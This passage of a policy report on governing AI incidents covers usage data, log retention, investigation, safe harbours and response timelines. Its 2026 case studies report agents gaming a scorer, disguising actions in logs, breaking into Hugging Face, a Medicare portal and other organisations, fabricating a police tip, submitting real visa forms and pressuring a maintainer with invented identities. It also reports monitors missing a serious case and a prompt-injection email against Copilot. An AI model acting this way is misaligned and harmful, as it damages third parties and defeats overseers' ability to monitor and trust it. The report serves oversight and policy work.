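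The institute would ideally repeat its tests after a model has a major update, after the developer connects it to new tools such as web search, and after outsiders find a better way to get round its safeguards. After release, testers can examine the public version without a special agreement or a launch deadline, but they still need the developer's help to switch off safeguards.

Repeated tests also show how quickly dangerous abilities spread to open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. AISI found that two recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. CAISI put one of the two, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind, but it measured general ability across five fields, including mathematics and science. It used two benchmarks with non-public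 questions so that the model could not have learned the answers in training. AISI's narrower measure is more useful for hacking. It suggests that software companies may have only about half a year to fix flaws that a leading closed model can exploit before a freely available model can exploit them too.

A regulator could use the same method on everyday products. If it had sent the benefits chatbot 200 questions with known answers every night, it could have seen wrong answers the morning after the 1 March update, 59 days before the supervisor noticed the problem. But this would have worked only if at least one question had concerned carers with part-time jobs. The regulator has to know what people ask to write a good set of questions.

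### Three kinds of usage data

Stein and colleagues divide information about AI in use into three kinds. They want governments to link all three, because each alone leaves out part of the chain from a model to a harm.

| Kind | Examples | Who holds it | How a government could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | How heavily each sector or region uses a model | Mainly the hosts that run models | Regular totals from hosts, business surveys |
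| Use | What requests are for, how often the AI uses tools such as a browser | Mainly application developers | Targeted legal requests, chat logs that users agree to share |
| Effects | Incidents, lost income, changes in employment | Affected people, public services, statistics offices | Incident reports, surveys, official statistics |

In the benefits case, evaluators could use integration data to see which offices had bought the chatbot, usage data to see how many carers had asked about the allowance, and claims records to see whether applications had fallen. Claims can fall for many reasons, but a fall only in the offices with the chatbot would be hard to attribute to anything else.

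Governments already collect comparable figures. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about their use of AI, and Britain's Office for National Statistics receives anonymised data from payment companies. User numbers can also determine which rules apply, as with the EU's strictest rules for online platforms, which start at 45 million users in the EU. Stein and colleagues suggest asking for a few figures first, studying them and then deciding what else to request. This is slower than demanding everything at once, but a small team can manage it.

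As with near misses, a company that must report how many accounts it closed for misuse may look for less misuse, so a regulator should also ask how much the company checked.

### What public data reveals about AI agents

A government can learn something about how AI is used without asking companies for anything. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AISI study, examined 177,436 tools that let AI agents do things such as read a database, send an email or click on a web page. Developers publish these tools in small programs called MCP servers, named after the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

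Stein collected servers from GitHub and the Smithery registry and used an AI model to sort their tools by what they did. "Perception" tools read information, "reasoning" tools analyse it, and "action" tools change something outside the agent. Fourteen people with advanced degrees each checked 100 labels and agreed with 81% of them. Stein used public download figures as a rough measure of use.

Action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Software and other IT work accounted for 67% of tools. Finance had more action tools than is usual for fields where mistakes are costly. The number of servers that let agents make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The institute tracked this growth with the Bank of England.

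The number of payment servers grew about 34-fold, while the total number of public tools grew about 36-fold over the same period. Payments therefore probably did not grow faster than other uses, although the comparison is inexact because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools. A financial regulator would still care about the absolute number of payment servers, because each one is another way for an agent to move money by mistake.

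The download figures have a bigger weakness, because they cover only about a fifth of the servers and the study counts each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a developer installs a browser server with 12 action tools and 8 perception tools, the download counts as 12 actions, even if the agent only reads pages. The 65% therefore describes what agents could do with the tools people installed, and the share of real actions may be quite different. The data also leave out private tools and don't show what a general browser tool is used for, which could be ordering lunch or applying for a loan.

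Public tools can still give early warning of features that AI companies later add to their products. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added one to its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. Tracking such tools is a cheap way for a regulator with a small budget to decide which companies to question, but it does not show whether anyone has been harmed.

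### Summaries of private conversations

The best evidence of how people use chatbots is in their conversations, which few people would want an official to read. Some developers therefore have an AI model write a short description of each conversation without names or other identifying details. Software groups similar descriptions, drops groups that are too small, and shows analysts only a title and a total for each remaining group. Anthropic's version is called Clio. According to Clio figures that Stein uses for comparison, 36% of Claude conversations in November 2025 fell under computing and mathematics and 16% under education.

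A summary like this can show that many people ask a chatbot about benefits, but usually not whether the answers were right. The rule that protects individuals also hides rare problems. If the system drops any group of fewer than 1,000 conversations and 600 carers ask about their allowance, their questions might disappear or end up in a large group called "questions about benefits", where nothing looks wrong. A summary also doesn't show what happened after the conversation, such as whether a carer gave up on a claim.

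The developer also decides how to sort the conversations. A regulator could ask it to rerun the analysis with a narrower question, such as how many users asked about a carer's allowance and received an answer based on last year's rules. Officials would still not need to read any conversations, though someone independent should check a sample of the results.

### Privacy and trade secrets

The privacy objection is stronger against governments than against companies. People tell chatbots about their health, debts and legal troubles, and a government can prosecute them or stop their benefits. If they suspect that officials are reading their chats, some will stop asking for help. Removing names only partly solves this, because a conversation about a rare illness in a small town may still identify someone. Asking users for consent protects them better, but Stein and colleagues warn that people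 who know they are sharing their chats are not a typical sample.

A regulator can learn much of what it needs without seeing users' conversations. For example, it can tell from monthly totals that a sector relies on one model. When totals are not enough, officials can examine records on a secure system that does not let them take copies away, or send the company a question and receive only the resulting table. If they need individual records, they can limit a legal request to one product, one period and a few fields. The law should also bar other agencies from using the records against the people in them, because technical safeguards cannot prevent a later government from changing how it uses data it already holds.

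Companies object that usage figures would show rivals where the profitable markets are. Statistics offices usually publish only totals to prevent this, but that protects little in a market with few companies. If two hosts serve a sector and the published total is 100 million requests, the host that handled 60 million can work out that its rival handled 40 million. The regulator would have to keep such figures confidential or publish them late.

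Complete secrecy also has drawbacks. Stein and colleagues point to conflicts between commercial interests and public safety in fields where governments have promised companies full confidentiality. They also suggest that some openness could help competition. A reasonable compromise is to keep company figures confidential but publish any finding about a risk to the public. Regular reports of totals and occasional narrow requests for data would meet most monitoring needs, so the case for giving governments permanent access to chat logs is weak.

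### A harm that passes the test

Stein and colleagues mention that usage data could show that many companies rely on the same few AI systems to screen CVs. In an invented example, eight care companies in one region buy screening software from different suppliers, but all of it runs on the same model. In tests before release, the model wrongly rejected 50 of 1,000 CVs from qualified people, or 5%. Human recruiters made mistakes at the same rate, so the model passed.

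Suppose 2,000 qualified people each apply to all eight companies. For simplicity, assume that human recruiters make mistakes independently and that the model always gives the same result for the same CV.

| | Eight human recruiters | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections | 800 | 800 |
| People wrongly rejected at least once | About 673 | 100 |
| People wrongly rejected by all eight | Almost certainly none | 100 |

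The total number of mistakes is the same, but the model's mistakes all fall on the same 100 people, who cannot get a job at any of the eight companies. In reality the model's decisions would vary a little, so somewhat fewer people would be rejected by all eight. Nobody involved can easily see the problem, because each company has a normal error rate and each of these applicants receives what look like ordinary rejections.

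The regulator learns from the model's host that care companies in the region rely almost entirely on one model, and the suppliers confirm that they use it to screen CVs. The regulator then requests three months of screening results from the eight companies. Each company uses the same secret formula to replace applicants' names with codes, so the regulator can match a person's applications across companies without knowing who they are.

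Many of the people whom all eight companies rejected were unqualified. The regulator therefore asks for those applicants' CVs, without names, and has experienced recruiters read them. The recruiters find the 100 good candidates, most of whom had spent several years out of work caring for a relative. The regulator can order the companies to have a person review these rejections, and testers can add CVs with long career breaks to the set they run through each new version of the model.

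## How a report is investigated

An incident report may contain little more than a date and a few sentences. Before a government can order a useful repair, someone has to decide whether the report deserves an investigation, secure the records, and work out what happened and why.

### Triage

Triage should account for how credible the report is, how severe the harm is, whether the harm is continuing, and how many other systems may have the same fault. The last two factors are reasons to look into the hypothetical benefits chatbot before a more dramatic failure that has already ended.

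Companies also search their own records for incidents. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model read, wrote and did. It reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). But the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August while collecting material for METR, which had also examined the OpenAI breach.

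Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first filter looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million. A person spending one minute on each would need about 90 working years to read them, so a Claude model reviewed them. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That result is reassuring only about internet access, because the filter would have excluded a harmful run that showed no sign of it. A regulator that receives a company's findings should ask which records the company didn't search.

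### Keeping the evidence

Companies delete logs quickly. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic at the time stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Suppose the chatbot's supplier also kept logs for 30 days. By the time the benefits office told the regulator on 4 May, the supplier would already have deleted the conversations from the first 34 days of wrong advice and all those from before the faulty update.

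Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies store complete logs for an initial period and extend it when an incident needs investigation. They recommend a longer initial period where an agent handles money or can access a user's accounts. Companies should also record every change to the model and the software around it. This record contains little private information, so a supplier could keep it for years. In the benefits case, investigators could use it to quickly identify the update of 1 March.

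Some business customers pay for an arrangement in which the developer stores none of their data. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that combines this arrangement with automated monitoring for misuse. Such monitoring can catch misuse that the developer knows how to recognise, but it helps less with a fault that nobody recognises until months later, when there may be no conversations left to read.

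Agents can also damage the evidence. In the Hugging Face case, about 7% of the transcripts outside investigators examined contained actions the agents had disguised, though all the examples they found were small tests. METR argued in October 2026 that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure. In practice, that means keeping a copy of the logs where the agents cannot reach it.

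Collecting, retaining and analyzing evidence is one of the ten practices in the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, but no federal rule prohibits a company from deleting its logs after a week. NIST is still working on the subject. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work.

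### Reconstructing events

Investigators next build a timeline. Two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, did this for the Hugging Face breach. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had improvised. The transcripts did not show when each action took place, so the researchers had to estimate the times.

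They also tested whether the records were complete by picking 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. However, many transcripts had gaps, so the data covered only a little over 90% of those agents' activity on the board. Any regulator that receives records from a company could run a similar check.

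Investigators sometimes need to rerun an incident, which requires the same model version, settings and tools. Public access to a newer version is a poor substitute. Wijk and colleagues could not query the research model behind most of the breach, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either.

### Tracing an action to an agent and its developer

The victim of a rogue agent usually sees an internet address, an account name and a list of requests. To identify the source, an investigator has to link the address to a computer, the computer to the customer who rented it, the customer to a particular run of an agent, and the run to a model and the instructions it received. Each link may be in a different company's records.

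Any of the links can mislead. Agents in the Hugging Face case reached the internet partly through computing space that belonged to another company's customer, so the address would have pointed to an uninvolved business. Names can also mislead, because an agent can choose its own. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) quotes the UK AISI's account of an agent that invented online identities and used them to pressure a real software maintainer. The maintainer had little reason to suspect a test by a developer or government. If the model is open-weight, there may be no developer with logs to consult.

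One way to trace traffic to an agent is to attach a verifiable label to everything it sends. That would help websites identify agents that stay within their limits, but an agent that has escaped its limits may send traffic without the label. A log kept where traffic leaves the developer's network is harder to avoid. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to route any network access that agents need through a monitored gateway. A victim could then give the developer a time and a network address to check against the gateway's records. Those records would miss the traffic if the agent found a way around the gateway, so investigators need the victim's logs as well as the developer's.

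### Finding the causes

Once the timeline is clear, Ezell and colleagues look for three kinds of cause. The table applies their framework to the benefits chatbot.

| Kind of cause | What it covers | Records that help | In the benefits case |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training, the developer's standing instructions, and the software that connects the model to its tools | Standing instructions, change records, logs of the connecting software | The update left out a rules file |
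| Context | The task, the tools and the information available | Users' questions, documents the system read, tool versions and error messages | Only last year's rules were available |
| Errors in carrying out the task | Missing or misreading information, choosing badly, or acting incorrectly | The model's written reasoning, its outputs and its actions | The chatbot answered without checking the date of the rules |

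The missing file could count as a system factor or as part of the context. Ezell and colleagues accept such overlaps and advise investigators to use whichever category helps them find a fix. Errors in carrying out the task are observable flaws in the system's behaviour, and the term does not imply a human-like mind.

The framework also shows why public information is rarely enough to explain an incident. In 2025, researchers found that a malicious email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal confidential data. The published accounts show that the software failed to filter the email, but not whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a request from its user or recognised it as suspicious and obeyed anyway. Only the logs and the model's written reasoning could help settle this, and Microsoft did not publish them.

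Even when the records are complete, the cause may be a combination of factors. When an update made one of OpenAI's models excessively flattering in April 2025, the company suspected a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial when it tested them separately.

A model's written reasoning can also lead investigators to the wrong cause. Anthropic's models had attacked real organisations during hacking exercises they were told were simulated. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind. It showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 the evidence from the most serious incident one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions.

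That comparison exaggerates the difference, since Anthropic asked the copies a direct question and the model in the incident often did not discuss the matter. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic reran the model from a point shortly before it committed to a harmful plan, with stronger signs that the target was real. The share of runs in which the model noted that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went on acting outside the exercise in about 45% of runs either way. It mostly stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

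An internet connection was left open by mistake, but Anthropic now thinks the models also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. So besides closing the connection, it has to change how it trains the models.

### Repair, restart and the victims

Under the federal guidance, a company should first stop the undesired activity, then verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. Before anything goes wrong, it should have a way to shut agents down and practise using it. Verifying containment addresses the main failure before the Hugging Face breach, when large-scale testing went ahead in July despite the warning signs in May. But the company decides when containment is good enough, and no authority has to approve the restart.

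OpenAI says it now monitors its agents' written reasoning, tools and actions more closely, according to Fortune (2026). A regulator should ask for proof that such changes would have worked. Anthropic, for example, tested its new monitors against its own incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but a set of monitors that review the model's reasoning afterwards missed the most serious case, because the model's mistaken reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Without that test, Anthropic might have relied on the second set to catch such cases.

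Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the federal guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The guidance does tell companies to coordinate with affected parties and to set up a channel for outside reports. The criticism is still fair in one important respect. Victims need to know which accounts the agent used, what it copied and whether it can get back in, but the guidance gives them no right to those answers, so they depend on the developer to provide them. NIST plans further work on the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, but Hugging Face, a victim of the test that went wrong, had none of these roles in it.

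### Passing on the lessons

A finding is most useful to organisations that could suffer the same failure. One outside partner had built all four exercises in which Anthropic's models reached real systems, so any other customer of the partner would want to know about the misconfiguration quickly. Anthropic has since set requirements for partners that run its unreleased models without the usual safeguards against hacking. It also published the transcript of the most serious incident so that others could analyse it.

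Developers can also turn lessons from incidents into tests. Anthropic built simulations based on its own incidents and those at other companies, including part of the Hugging Face attack. In one simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the improvement means for real use. Its pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this serious, so the published incidents gave it situations that its own testers had not thought of.

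### Three inquiries in 2026

The incidents of 2026 led to three quite different kinds of inquiry.

| | Anthropic on its own incidents | METR and Redwood on Hugging Face | EU AI Office on both companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Its own transcripts, models, training data and staff | Six days on site, selected data, interviews with nine researchers | Voluntary documents, then formal requests for information |
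| Main finding | Biased reasoning and recklessness, not just a faulty setup | About 1,200 agents communicated without permission, and about 700 joined the attack | No findings announced by mid-October |
| Left unanswered | Where in training the behaviour came from | How the behaviour arose in training, how well safeguards worked, whether the repairs are adequate | Whether the companies' containment was adequate, and how far the law covers testing |

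Anthropic had by far the best access. It could examine the models' internal activity and search its training data, but it found no single root cause. It had studied the January incident only briefly, and its assessment did not cover the separate incident that the UK AISI had reported. Although it was frank about its mistakes, outsiders could not tell what it had chosen not to examine. It therefore signed an agreement with METR for an investigation of at least eight weeks, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators.

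OpenAI set narrower terms. It chose the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and the later intrusion into its own systems. OpenAI and the investigators, who took no payment, agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say they noted every important removal, but one of the gaps they noted concerns how the main model was trained.

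Within those limits, the investigators found things that OpenAI's early account had not explained. The agents apparently entered Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, and only secondarily to steal the answers. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way, which encouraged them to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice and gave them many more transcripts, which led them to revise their account substantially.

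The investigators had so much data that they had to rely on AI for much of the analysis. They used about $400,000 worth of free computing services from OpenAI to run GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the breach. They warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and that they could not rule out deliberate deception. A second model from another developer would have been a useful check.

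OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also brought in CrowdStrike, a security firm, to validate key findings. All of this was voluntary, and Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to publish so much detail.

The AI Office knew less than either group at the start, but it could demand answers. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had both handed over documents voluntarily, but that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen, who did not name the companies, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Under the AI Act, a company that gives incorrect or misleading answers to such a request risks a fine.

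Officials who send a written request receive only what they know to ask for. For example, the AI Office would have had to know about the agents' message board to request its contents. The published findings of Wijk and colleagues can help the office ask better questions, and it could use its powers to ask about the subjects that OpenAI excluded from their inquiry. Legislators have also sent written questions, with less legal force. IAPP reports that US senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack, with answers due on 1 October.

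### What GovAI recommends

The GovAI brief, by Zaheed Kara, responds to the weaknesses of these inquiries and of the reporting laws. It recommends that policymakers:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways of attributing actions to agents;
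5. specify which data frontier developers must preserve;
6. pilot safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports;
7. require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and ensure that the whole industry learns the lessons.

The rule on preserving data is the most urgent because an investigation body created later cannot recover logs that companies have already deleted. The rule would also make independent investigations and attribution easier. Its main drawback is the risk to privacy, which lawmakers could limit by requiring full logs only for tests and high-risk uses.

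### A permanent investigation body

Arnold and Llerena want a federal body that can investigate serious AI incidents. According to Common Dreams, they argue that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to establish the technical facts of the Hugging Face breach, and that everyone who had examined it did so with OpenAI's consent. Their proposed body could compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR. METR has proposed that companies log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, The Decoder reports.

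In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the UK AISI all disclosed cases within a few months. This weakens the first argument against a permanent body, which is that it would need scarce specialists and might have too little to do between major incidents. The cost is also manageable. Computing for the six-day inquiry at OpenAI was worth about 4% of CAISSI's annual budget, so five similar inquiries a year would cost about $2 million for computing, plus salaries.

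A better objection is that forcing people to give evidence could make them less open. Wijk and colleagues relied on conversations with cooperative researchers, who might have said much less with a company lawyer beside them. To reduce this risk, investigators could have the power to obtain evidence while a separate regulator decides on fines, as in aviation.

On balance, there is a strong case for a small permanent body. It could keep a core of investigators and hire others for large cases. The law could list the events that trigger an inquiry, so that neither the company nor a minister decides whether to hold one. Invited outsiders would still be useful for less serious incidents, where a voluntary visit can start within days.

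### Protection for early reports

A safe harbour is meant to overcome companies' fear of liability. The objection is that a company could behave carelessly and escape the consequences by confessing, which would remove the deterrent meant to protect its victims.

An invented example shows when the objection holds. A developer's agent breaks a safety rule that carries a €10 million fine. If the developer conceals the incident and outsiders discover it, the developer pays another €5 million. Under a safe harbour, a developer that reports promptly pays only €2.5 million.

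| | Outsiders find 20% of such incidents | Outsiders find 80% of such incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of silence | €3 million | €12 million |
| Cost of reporting without a safe harbour | €10 million | €10 million |
| Cheaper choice without a safe harbour | Silence | Report |
| Cost of reporting with a safe harbour | €2.5 million | €2.5 million |

If outsiders find only 20% of incidents, a developer that thinks only about money stays silent and expects to pay €3 million. With the safe harbour, it reports the incident and pays €2.5 million, so the government learns about the incident and the developer has almost as much reason as before to prevent it. If outsiders find 80%, the developer would have reported even without the safe harbour. The discount then reduces what it pays by €7.5 million and seriously weakens deterrence.

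Safe-harbour protection is therefore most useful for failures inside a developer's own tests, which outsiders rarely see. It makes little sense for an intrusion the victim has already noticed, as Hugging Face had. Companies also care about their reputation and what their staff think, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed serious incidents in 2026 without a safe harbour. But OpenAI's long silence about the German wiki suggests that these motives are not always enough to prompt disclosure.

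Setting conditions on the developer's protection can address much of the remaining objection. The developer would have to report the incident before outsiders found it, preserve its logs, cooperate with investigators and carry out the repair. Victims could still claim compensation, and a company that repeated the same failure would lose its protection. A developer could still report only the incidents that make it look responsible, so a pilot should include random checks of the developer's logs for unreported incidents.

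## How long detection and response have taken in practice

Few AI incidents have enough public dates to show how long each step took. The table lists seven cases, including one that predates modern AI. A blank cell means the date is unknown or the step has not happened.

| Case | Began | Detected | Government told | First official action | Lasting measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | By 9 October, police statement | |
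| 20 visa applications | May 2026 | Late September | 8 October | By 9 October, White House demands | |
| Medicare statistics portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September | 11 September, agency starts triage | Law planned for 2027 |
| Break-in by a Claude model | January 2026 | August | | | |
| Break-ins by a Gemini model | | Probably by early August 2026 | | | |
| Sexualised images made with Grok | Late December 2025 | Start of January 2026 | Through the news | 2 January, Indian order | 8 July, EU ban adopted |
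| Robodebt, Australia | 2015 | December 2014, warning before launch | Ran the scheme itself | January 2017, ombudsman's inquiry | November 2019, method halted |

### Two kinds of false form

Anthropic had told one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, to complete tasks on randomly chosen websites. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), which relies on a local television station's reporting, at about 11:30 pm on 18 July the model opened a Philadelphia police page about a real unsolved killing, made up an eyewitness account and submitted it. The tip went into police records, but the email notification went to spam.

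Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. It told the police nine days after that, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). If the state reporting laws had covered a false tip, nine days would have met California's deadline but missed the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois.

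The police had the tip all along, but reading it sooner would probably not have exposed the model, because only Anthropic's logs connected the tip to an AI system. A detective would have seen an ordinary witness account, perhaps a mistaken one.

Hoefer recounts that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the model sent one application in May and 19 in August. Anthropic discovered the applications in late September and told the department on 8 October. The department did not process any of them.

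The application in May therefore went unnoticed for at least three and a half months, and the other 19 followed in that time. Anthropic could have prevented those 19 by spotting the first one and cutting off the model's access to the live site.

Anthropic found the police tip after it had finished its wider search for break-ins. Such a search can easily miss a false form, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates the form submissions as significantly less severe. Even the break-ins had been hard to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates one to January, at least six months before the company noticed it.

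The White House reacted to the visa case within about a day. Curi and colleagues report that its task force called notification and repair "not optional" and warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", but did not set out any penalties.

### Delays on both sides in the Medicare case

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, running without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. According to a timeline Information Age built from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. At about 4 or 5 am on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. It was still 18 June in the United States, which explains why Australian officials and the press usually count 84 days until OpenAI's notice,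 although the Australian dates give 83.

OpenAI's security staff found the incident in a review of "billions" of past runs, which the company had started after the Hugging Face breach. They had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, 29 days later. The company has since said it wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

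The government then took two weeks to go from an unread email to a public announcement:

- **10 September, 2:42 am:** the email arrives in an inbox for security tips from the public.
- **11 September, 2:12 pm:** staff find it in their daily check of the inbox.
- **14 September:** after a weekend, they begin to test whether the flaw is real, and work to strengthen the portal is under way.
- **15 September:** they confirm the flaw, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence service.
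- **19 September:** word has reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator.
- **22 September:** the agency contacts OpenAI for details for the first time.
- **24 September:** the prime minister makes the breach public, as reported in SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

The 12-day delay in contacting OpenAI is the hardest to excuse, because the company had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its first email. The technical staff did better and were working on the portal's defences within four days, before most of the senior officials had heard about the problem.

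OpenAI knew about the flaw for 29 days without telling the people who could repair it. This mattered even though the agent had finished its task in June, because anyone else who found the flaw during that time could have used it.

The wider response is unfinished. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had introduced measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), examined reporting obligations, criminal offences and how agencies pass on urgent news. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

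### What Google's two months can show

Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that a Gemini model had broken into three companies, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta. The news came out in September, so Google probably knew by early August. The break-ins happened during a test run by an outside laboratory, whose staff may have known earlier.

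It is not publicly known whether Google told any government during those weeks, so its public silence is poor evidence that it was slow to notify officials. The German wiki raises a similar doubt, because the date of OpenAI's report to the European Commission is secret.

### Sexualised images and the EU ban

Some harms from consumer products are visible almost as soon as they begin. In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in AI model, Grok, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. Most of the victims were women, and some were children. Grok posted many of the images publicly, and governments learned of the practice the same way everyone else did. By the start of January it had caused an international outcry.

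Regulators responded quickly. India's technology ministry ordered X on 2 January to deal with the material and report back within 72 hours. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. X announced limits on editing pictures of real people in mid-January.

A new EU prohibition took longer. A summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), reports that the Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include a ban. In March 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament each added one to their versions. Legislators adopted the final text on 8 July, about six months after the outcry, and the EU published it on 24 July.

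The ban covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. It applies to apps built for this purpose, but a provider of a general image tool also breaks the rule if such results are reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the tool lacks adequate safeguards.

Six months is fast for EU legislation. The original AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption. Legislators were already considering the Omnibus when the outcry began, so they could add the ban to a text they wanted to pass for other reasons. A separate law would probably have taken much longer.

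The six-month figure also depends on when the count begins. An app called DeepNude, which generated fake nude pictures of women from ordinary photographs, attracted worldwide press coverage in June 2019. The Council's text was aimed at "nudifier apps" in general, so the count could start with DeepNude. By that measure, the EU took seven years to ban a publicly known harm.

### Robodebt, where the warning came first

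Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. It used simple automated calculations, not machine learning, but it is the best-documented case of a government failing to stop its own faulty system.

The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had been entitled to. This method fails for anyone with irregular work. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in total, and correctly claimed benefits while out of work for the other half. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when they earned nothing, so they appear to have hidden earnings and receive a demand for money they do not owe.

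Government lawyers advised in December 2014 that averaging might not be lawful without new legislation. Officials went ahead in 2015 and automated much of the process the following year. By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many complaints, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, had opened an inquiry. The Ombudsman's report recommended fairer procedures but did not settle whether the debts were legal. In March 2017 a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, but the government kept using averaging and did not appeal the ruling.

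The Australian government stopped relying on income averaging alone in November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court. That was almost five years after the legal warning and more than two and a half years after the tribunal's ruling. In May 2020 it agreed to repay A$721 million. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

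The government already had the information, so no reporting deadline would have shortened this delay. The same departments ran the scheme, received the complaints and decided whether to continue it. An outside authority with the power to suspend the scheme could have acted on the tribunal's ruling in 2017.

### How long withdrawing a medicine takes

Medicines provide a much larger sample. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-Marketing Withdrawal of 462 Medicinal Products Because of Adverse Drug Reactions*, searched the world literature for drugs that regulators or manufacturers withdrew between 1953 and 2013. For each drug, they compared the year an adverse reaction was first reported with the year a country first withdrew it.

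The median interval was six years. It was one year or less for a quarter of the drugs and 15 years or more for another quarter. The intervals did not consistently shorten over the six decades, although countries built national reporting systems during that time. Withdrawal also tended to be local, with 179 of the drugs withdrawn in just one country and only 43 withdrawn worldwide.

The six years include both the time needed to recognise a pattern and the time needed to act on it. A patient who develops liver failure while taking a drug might have become ill anyway, so the first report is only a signal and regulators need more cases. In 72% of the withdrawals, the evidence still consisted of anecdotal reports. The figure also leaves out harmful drugs that were never withdrawn.

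A newer study, *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017), followed 222 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 71 later had a safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a new warning of the most serious kind or a public safety notice. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. This does not show that regulators had become faster, because the study counted from approval, not from the first reaction, and most of the events were warnings.

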